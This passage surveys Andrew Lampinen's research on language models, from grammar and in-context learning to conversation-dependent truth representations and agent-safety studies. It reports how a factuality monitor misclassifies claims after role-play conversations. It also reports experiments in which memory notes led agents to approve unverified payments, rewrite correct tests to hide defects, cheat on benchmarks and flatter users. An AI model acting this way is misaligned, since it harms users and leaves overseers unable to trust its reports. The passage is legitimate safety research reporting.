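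In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had received neither. When he gave large models a simple prompt with much less material than the human training, they consistently outperformed the people, and they still did well on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had seen. He also reanalyzed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the difficult sentences at first.

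The prompt may have taught the models the task, so that their scores do not reflect what they already knew, but practice may have done the same for the people. A fair comparison can test both groups unprepared or both after a short introduction, whereas the original study tested people after practice and models without any. Lampinen's result does not show that models always process nested sentences correctly in ordinary text.

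He and Dasgupta took similar care in the content-effects study. The first version of the preprint had no human participants and gave the models no instructions before the tasks. When the team later wrote instructions for people, they gave the models closely matching ones. The Wason task still differed, because people clicked on cards one at a time and could change their minds, while the models chose between complete answers.

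In online threads in 2022 and 2023, Lampinen argued that researchers should measure human ability rather than assume it. On the Wason task, for example, even academic mathematicians have scored below 50% on arbitrary rules. Measured results also depend on who takes the test. People with more mathematical education tend to do better on this task, but Lampinen and colleagues acknowledged that they could not examine the effect of that education among their online participants.

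Lampinen also distinguished between performing as well as people and understanding language as they do. The content effects show that a model can learn a lot from text alone about what is true or plausible, since otherwise believability could not influence its answers. But people also learn from physical experience and actively use language to communicate. The 2024 paper suggests that such participation may be key to understanding meaning as people do, which was also a theme of his work with Adam Santoro on symbols.

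### In-context learning and fine-tuning

Lampinen's next major question was how the way language models receive information affects what they can do with it. Other researchers had discovered the "reversal curse", in which a model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" often cannot answer "Who is A's son?" Models can easily answer such questions when the fact is in their input. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Arslan Chaudhry, Stephanie Chan and colleagues compared learning from fine-tuning with learning from the input under controlled conditions. Lampinen, Chaudhry and Chan contributed equally.

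They used invented facts so that Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model they tested, could not have learned the answers beforehand. One group of tests used an existing set of descriptions of fictional celebrities. In the training data, a name such as Daphne Barrington came before its description, "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the test, the model was given the description and had to pick the name from four options. It was right nearly every time when the whole training set was included in its input. After fine-tuning on the same data, its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning had trained it to produce the names that came after their descriptions in other training examples, and it chose those names whatever the question.

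For a second reversal test, the team wrote 100 comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and asked the model whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. In-context learning again did better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. A syllogism test used 69 pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", from which the model had to infer that all troff are yomp. In-context learning did much better than fine-tuning, which still produced some correct inferences, perhaps because word associations alone sometimes lead to the right conclusion.

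The most realistic test had 110 categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relationships taken from the real world but all the key words replaced by nonsense. The facts were spread over 2,200 short articles. In-context learning had a moderate advantage overall, with several exceptions:

- Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, probably because related facts offered another route to the answer. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may find it easier to conclude that eagles are birds if it has also learned that eagles have wings.
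- When training gave only one fact about a category, both methods had great difficulty inferring its other properties.
- A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with in-context learning than with fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms.

Nonsense words may also have made in-context learning look weaker than it is. When the team replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model became much worse at using a long input.

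To address this, the team had the model reason about the training data before fine-tuning on it. They prompted a model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences, so that "trillips are taller than zax" also produced "zax are shorter than trillips". They also gave it the full set of documents and asked it to work out what followed from each one in light of the others. Adding these inferences to the training data greatly improved fine-tuning, which then often matched or outperformed in-context learning. The new sentences made explicit what the original data had implied, without adding outside information. The method takes more computation during training and works only for inferences that the model can already make in context.

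Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) reached a different result with artificial grammars in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They trained 18 open models of up to 13 billion parameters on strings of symbols, then tested whether the models gave higher probability to new grammatical strings than to strings with one error. Fine-tuning was usually better than in-context learning when the training and test strings came from the same grammar. When the researchers changed some of the rules, the two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the grammar closest to the original.

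The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of generalization. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether models could recognize more examples of a pattern, and hundreds of training examples help with that. Lampinen's team tested whether models could draw conclusions that followed logically from facts but had a different form. In a side experiment with an invented mathematical procedure, Lampinen's team found that in-context learning worked better than fine-tuning with few examples, but fine-tuning improved as examples were added. Ghosh and colleagues found that in-context learning performance dropped most with symbols that models had rarely seen in training, much as Gemini had done poorly with nonsense names.

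### Latent learning

In September 2025, Lampinen, McClelland and others offered a broader explanation of such failures in a paper on latent learning, which means learning things before they are useful. A rat that explores a maze without a reward can later use what it learned to find food. Lampinen and his co-authors argued that neural networks are poor at this because training changes their weights only to improve performance on the training task. A network that learns "B's mother is A" gets better at producing that sentence, but training does not prepare it to answer questions about A.

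Their codebook task isolates the problem. A codebook is a list that pairs symbols with codes, for example "red is 7, blue is 4". During training, the model sees complete codebooks and practices encoding messages, but some entries never come up in the messages for their codebook. The model learns to repeat all the definitions, and it can encode a message with any entry when the codebook is in its input. Without the codebook, it can still use the entries it has practiced but fails on the others, even though it can repeat their definitions.

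Lampinen and his colleagues proposed adding an episodic memory, much like the fast system in McClelland's theory of complementary learning systems. If the model can retrieve the training example that contains the codebook, the definition is back in its input and it can use the missing entry through in-context learning. Retrieval also helped with reversals, and it helped agents navigate to objects they had passed but never needed to find.

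In these experiments, however, the researchers used "oracle" retrieval, which relies on prior information about which past examples are relevant and always includes at least one. A real system would have to recognize that an old experience matters to a new question, which can be difficult because the experience had nothing to do with its earlier tasks. HCAM, Lampinen's earlier memory for agents, learned to select its own memories, but in tasks that rewarded it for doing so.

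The model learned to make good use of retrieved memories only if its training also included examples in which information early in the input helped with something later in the same input, such as a codebook followed by a message to encode.

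## Model representations, the move to Anthropic and work on agent safety, 2026

In January 2026, Lampinen, Li and three other DeepMind colleagues published *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They found that a model's internal representation of the same claim can change with the preceding conversation, from false at the start to true by the end. One of the colleagues, Murray Shanahan, had earlier proposed that researchers describe language models as playing roles.

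### Representations that change during a conversation

Other concepts besides validity and plausibility also correspond to directions in a model's representations. A direction assigns a weight to each number in the representation, and the weighted sum is a score for how strongly the concept is present. Earlier researchers had found directions that separate true statements from false ones, which raised hopes of building a lie detector for language models.

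Lampinen and colleagues looked for such a "factuality" direction mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They had another language model write yes/no questions about basic facts, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. They gave Gemma each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No", and recorded its internal activity as it processed the answer. The team then used logistic regression, a standard method for separating two categories, on 90% of the questions to find the weights that best distinguished true answers from false ones. They checked the result on the other 10%.

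If $\phi(q, a)$ is the score for answer $a$ to question $q$, the margin for a set of questions $Q$ is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q_i \in Q} \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big],$$

where $a_i^+$ is the true answer and $a_i^-$ the false one. A positive margin means that the direction separates the answers correctly overall, and a negative margin means that it has them the wrong way round.

One of the questions was "Do you experience qualia?" Qualia are subjective conscious experiences, and the researchers counted "No" as the factual answer. Suppose "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −1 before any conversation, so the question adds 3 to the margin. After a long conversation in which the model has talked about being conscious, "No" might score −1 and "Yes" 1, so the question would subtract 2. These numbers are invented, but the margin for the consciousness questions did turn negative in this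 way.

Before testing conversations, the team ran a simpler experiment in which they told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with wrong answers. The margin for new factual questions reversed, and so did the margin for a direction fitted to questions about ethics. One explanation was that the first direction may have always represented the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one, rather than truth itself. The researchers therefore refitted it with opposite-day examples in the training set, so that it had to pick out true answers whether or not the model was supposed to give them.

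They used this stricter direction for two conversations that other models or people had written. In the first, which Shanahan had already published, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the second, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The team replayed each script as if Gemma had produced the model's side. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative. The percentage of questions Gemma answered correctly also changed.

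| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | 0 |

The results were similar when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation. Stories had much less effect. A science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed the margin, and a story about a language model that becomes conscious changed it only somewhat, even though the character had Gemma's name. The margin therefore changed less when Gemma read about an idea than when it appeared to have defended one. Model size may also matter, since the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed the same reversals and the 4-billion version showed little change.

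### What the changes mean for monitoring and consciousness

A monitor built on the factuality direction would have classified the claim "I experience qualia" as false at the start of the conversation and true at the end. Checking the monitor on general facts during the conversation would not have revealed the problem, because it would still have classified those correctly. The same concern applies to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into separate features, because researchers who use them usually assume that each feature keeps its meaning throughout a text.

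Controlling a model through its representations presents a similar difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction to Gemma's activity just before it answered, then shifted the activity along that direction. This made "Yes" more likely when there was no earlier conversation, but "No" more likely after the chakras conversation. In the consciousness conversation it again made "Yes" more likely, so a method that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

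Lampinen and his co-authors concluded that the model's representations fit the role it is playing at that moment, and they preferred this description of the reversal to saying that its beliefs had changed. In one test, they used a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious, and Gemma's margin swung back and forth as it took each side. In another, they added a final exchange to the chakras conversation in which the model criticizes its earlier replies, and the margin moved part of the way back. The reversal is therefore not evidence that Gemma came to believe it was conscious. The experiment also could not have settled whether Gemma is conscious, since the researchers decided beforehand which answer to count as true.

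They tested only a few conversations and did not find the mechanism behind the changes. They also measured the factuality direction after the answer had appeared, so the main experiments do not show that the direction causes the model's answers. A second model, Qwen3 14B, showed the opposite-day reversal, but it answered the consciousness questions at about chance level from the start, so it could not test the main result.

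### The move to Anthropic

Lampinen's home page still listed DeepMind as his employer on April 2, 2026, and his X profile listed Anthropic by May 22. The Stanford Psychology Podcast, which interviewed him for a series about alumni in industry, introduced him that summer as a Member of Technical Staff at Anthropic, a title that does not indicate his team.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), which Lampinen co-authored, appeared in late May and lists Anthropic among its affiliations. It returns to a subject he had studied with Surya Ganguli, the order in which simple networks learn patterns of different strengths. The team studied a network that learns several tasks at once but has room for only $N$ features. They proved that the best such network keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility, which is how often the task occurs multiplied by the feature's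 strength within the task.

Suppose one task makes up 90% of the data and another 10%, and each has one feature of strength 1 and one of strength 0.25. The common task's features have utilities of 0.9 and 0.225, and the rare task's have 0.1 and 0.025. A network with room for two features learns only the common task, however long it trains, but one with room for three can begin to learn the rare task. Huang and colleagues also trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with new tasks, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones. In the small models, training on common tasks tended to erase what the model had just learned about a rare task before the next example of it appeared.

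Lampinen is the last author of two papers from the fall of 2026 on AI agents, here meaning language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a file editor or a booking system. Both papers' lead authors did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, where outside researchers work on AI safety.

### The memory trap

Lampinen's work on latent learning had emphasized the benefits of retrieving past experience. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, November 2026) examined how such retrieval can cause harm. Many agents now keep notes about a user between sessions. The researchers studied what happens when an agent applies one of these notes in a situation where the note does not fit, even though nobody has tampered with it and the user has not asked for anything harmful.

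In each experiment, an agent first completed a harmless task and wrote a note about it. The researchers then started a new session with a different task and gave the agent the note, a transcript of the first session, or no memory. They chose second tasks where the right behavior did not depend on the first task, so any increase in harmful behavior came from the memory.

Liang and colleagues distinguished two ways this can happen. In write-time overgeneralization, the agent writes a memory that covers situations where the lesson of the original session does not apply. For example, a user says "no need to check with me" about deleting one file, and the agent writes that the user never wants to confirm anything. In read-time overgeneralization, the agent applies a memory to situations outside its written scope. A transcript records exactly what happened, so any harm it causes must come from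 read-time overgeneralization.

To study unsafe actions, the researchers had agents do 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to go ahead without asking. The later tasks were simulated but serious, and each contained a reason to check with the user. In one, a user asked the agent to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the account in all ten runs without memory, but applied the configuration in all ten when its memory held a note from one of the chores.

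Permission given during coding chores also carried over to everyday tasks in areas such as housing, immigration and medical care. Agents with notes even skipped safety checks that they could have run without disturbing the user. A user saying "you should prioritize speed here" during a chore was enough to cause this, though it usually had a smaller effect than permission to skip confirmation.

Another model rated 93% of 599 notes as going further than the user's instruction. Better notes would not solve the whole problem, because notes that seemed fairly narrow led to nearly as many unsafe actions as the broadest ones, and for Claude Opus 4.8 an exact transcript did as much harm as a note.

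A second set of experiments tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In the first session, a user described a painful event and asked for kindness. In a later session, the agent judged the user's work. All five Claude models became 26 to 35 percentage points more likely to prefer the user's poem to a better one. The effect was smaller in mathematics, where Opus 4.7, for instance, missed errors in 22% of incorrect solutions with a note and 16% without one.

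Notes from users who had asked for strict criticism had a larger effect in the opposite direction. With these notes, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

In the last experiments, the agent first completed ten sessions in which a software test was out of date. The code was correct and the agent could not edit it, so the agent properly changed the test. The researchers then gave the agent a correct test and defective code, such as a permission check that granted unknown users an administrator's rights. The agent should have left the failing test alone and reported the problem, but agents with notes often rewrote the test to accept the faulty result, which hid the defect.

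The researchers also used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The table shows results for the five Claude models without memory and with notes.

| Model | Unsafe actions in everyday tasks | Defects hidden by changing a test | Increase in cheating on ImpossibleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0% → 79% | 11% → 78% | 4 points |
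| Opus 4.7 | 1% → 58% | 12% → 77% | 19 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% → 39% | 3% → 82% | 16 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% → 16% | 5% → 41% | 45 points |
| Fable 5 | 1% → 5% | 0% → 5% | 1 point |

On ImpossibleBench, notes had a larger effect on the newer Sonnet and Opus models than on the older ones, and raised the share of runs in which Opus 4.8 cheated from 29% to 74%. For unsafe actions, notes had a larger effect on the older models. Greater capability therefore did not consistently make the problem better or worse.

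Notes barely changed the behavior of Fable 5, the strongest model tested, on the three measures in the table. But with notes calling for strict criticism, it reported flaws in 54% of sound arguments. Its cheating rate was low partly because the researchers counted runs that reached a limit of 300 messages as not cheating. Among the runs that finished, notes raised the rate from 22% to 34%. In the experiment on hidden defects, a safety filter ended many of its sessions early, and these also counted as harmless.

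OpenAI's GPT-5.6 usually wrote narrower notes than the Claude models, but notes still increased the share of defects it hid, from 36% to 96%. It declined to finish nearly all the ImpossibleBench tasks, so the researchers could not compare its cheating rates.

These percentages do not estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. Liang and his co-authors wrote the first sessions themselves and chose later tasks that the memories did not fit. They loaded one memory automatically, whereas a deployed agent may have to choose among many. They proposed recording who gave a permission and for what task, and having the agent ask again before it relies on a remembered preference to do something irreversible. They did not test these remedies. They recommended that developers judge any remedy by the agent's behavior, since a note that looks safe can still cause harm.

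### Teams of agents with different users

In October, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examined the problems that arise when several people's agents share a limited resource. It compared one coordinator agent that served everyone with teams in which each agent served one person. The shared resource was a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar or a group order. Teams whose agents could exchange messages did worse than the coordinator in all four environments.

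The clinic's calendar was already full, so to fit in an urgent patient, an agent had to move a routine patient's appointment to a new time and tell that patient. A case counted as a success only if the urgent patient got an appointment before the deadline and the routine patient got a new one. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator succeeded in 84.3% of cases and the team in 70.5%.

Opus 5's agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day because they would not move a routine appointment. Missing information was not the main reason for their failures. In the scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of the failed cases. The Opus 5 team did better when the researchers removed the message channel, probably because the agents could still share information through patient notes without the distraction of messages.

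Paliskara and colleagues then gave every agent in the team three further instructions:

- Do not offer an urgent patient any alternative to a visit that day.
- Act on information about a patient even if it comes from someone else, such as a relative.
- Make the booking before ending the call.

The team's success rate rose to 95.3%. With Claude Sonnet 5 it rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, compared with 74.2% for the coordinator. The coordinators were tested without these instructions, so a team might not beat a coordinator that had them. Still, the gains show that much of the team's disadvantage came from how the agents handled bookings, and that separate agents can do this task well. The remedy was specific to the clinic; for group orders, preventing an agent from checking out until it had read its messages helped more.

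### Views on language about AI and on risk

In October 2026, Lampinen published a blog post defending metaphorical and anthropomorphic terms for AI. The linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie had taken the opposite view in January, in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* (2026). They objected to descriptions of AI systems as friends or tutors that answer questions and make mistakes. They argued that such language can hide important limitations of what they call "probabilistic automation systems", which work very differently from human thought. They also pointed out that companies use words such as "reasoning" to sell their products.

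Lampinen's papers use human terms selectively. In January he and his co-authors put "beliefs" in quotation marks and preferred to speak of role play. Role play is also a human metaphor, but it fits the evidence better because an actor can switch sides in an argument as quickly as Gemma did. *The Memory Trap* includes a comparison with human memory, in which people often keep the gist of an event but lose the details. This suggests why a note might preserve a preference but not its conditions. The experiments measure the resulting behavior without assuming that an agent remembers as a person does.

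Bender and Inie's objection is stronger outside research papers, where readers may see a word like "sycophancy" without the definition and measurements that limit its meaning. But if researchers avoided such words, they would lose comparisons that suggest what to test.

*Worse Together* contains the clearest statement on AI risk in these papers. Citing an earlier review of the dangers of multi-agent systems, Lampinen and his two co-authors wrote that conflict and poor coordination among agents "carry a chance of catastrophic risk". Their own experiments show worse results for groups of users, not catastrophes. They added that a team leader, one of their remedies, may not be available in unplanned encounters between different users' agents, and they called for research on training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users. The papers make proposals for research and system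 design but take no position on regulation or the pace of AI development.
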